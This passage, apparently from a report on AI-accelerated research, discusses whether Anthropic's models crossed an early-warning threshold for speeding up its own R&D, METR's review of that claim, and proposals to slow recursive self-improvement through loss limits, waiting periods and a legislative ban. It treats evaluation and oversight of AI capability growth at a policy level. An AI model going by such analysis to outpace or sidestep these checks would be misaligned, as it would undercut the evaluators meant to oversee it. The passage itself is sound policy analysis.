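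Later models came closer to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

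A threshold near 2 is hard to apply when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. The same data can support opposite conclusions, so the result depends heavily on whether the company has to prove it is below the threshold or an evaluator has to prove it is above. Arena results could not narrow that range because they don't measure how quickly a company's research is moving.

### Proposals to slow the loop

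Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's response, a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

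In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In the small model of compounding, such a wait would lengthen each round but leave $b$ unchanged. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year, even if AI did all the other work instantly. The wait would give evaluators time between rounds, but the gain in each round could still grow.

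US Representative Greg Casar has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and *Reason* described the ban in November 2026 as a priority of his for the next Congress. A ban would need to define the term precisely. If it covered every agent that edits its own scaffold, it would apply to ELITE and to much ordinary research on coding agents. Limiting it to fully automated research would exclude the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, where people still made the most important contributions.

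Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect established companies from competitors. Fixed costs such as outside testing do burden small companies more. A wait that applied only to much stronger models would mainly restrict the companies already at the frontier, although it could also delay a competitor trying to overtake them.
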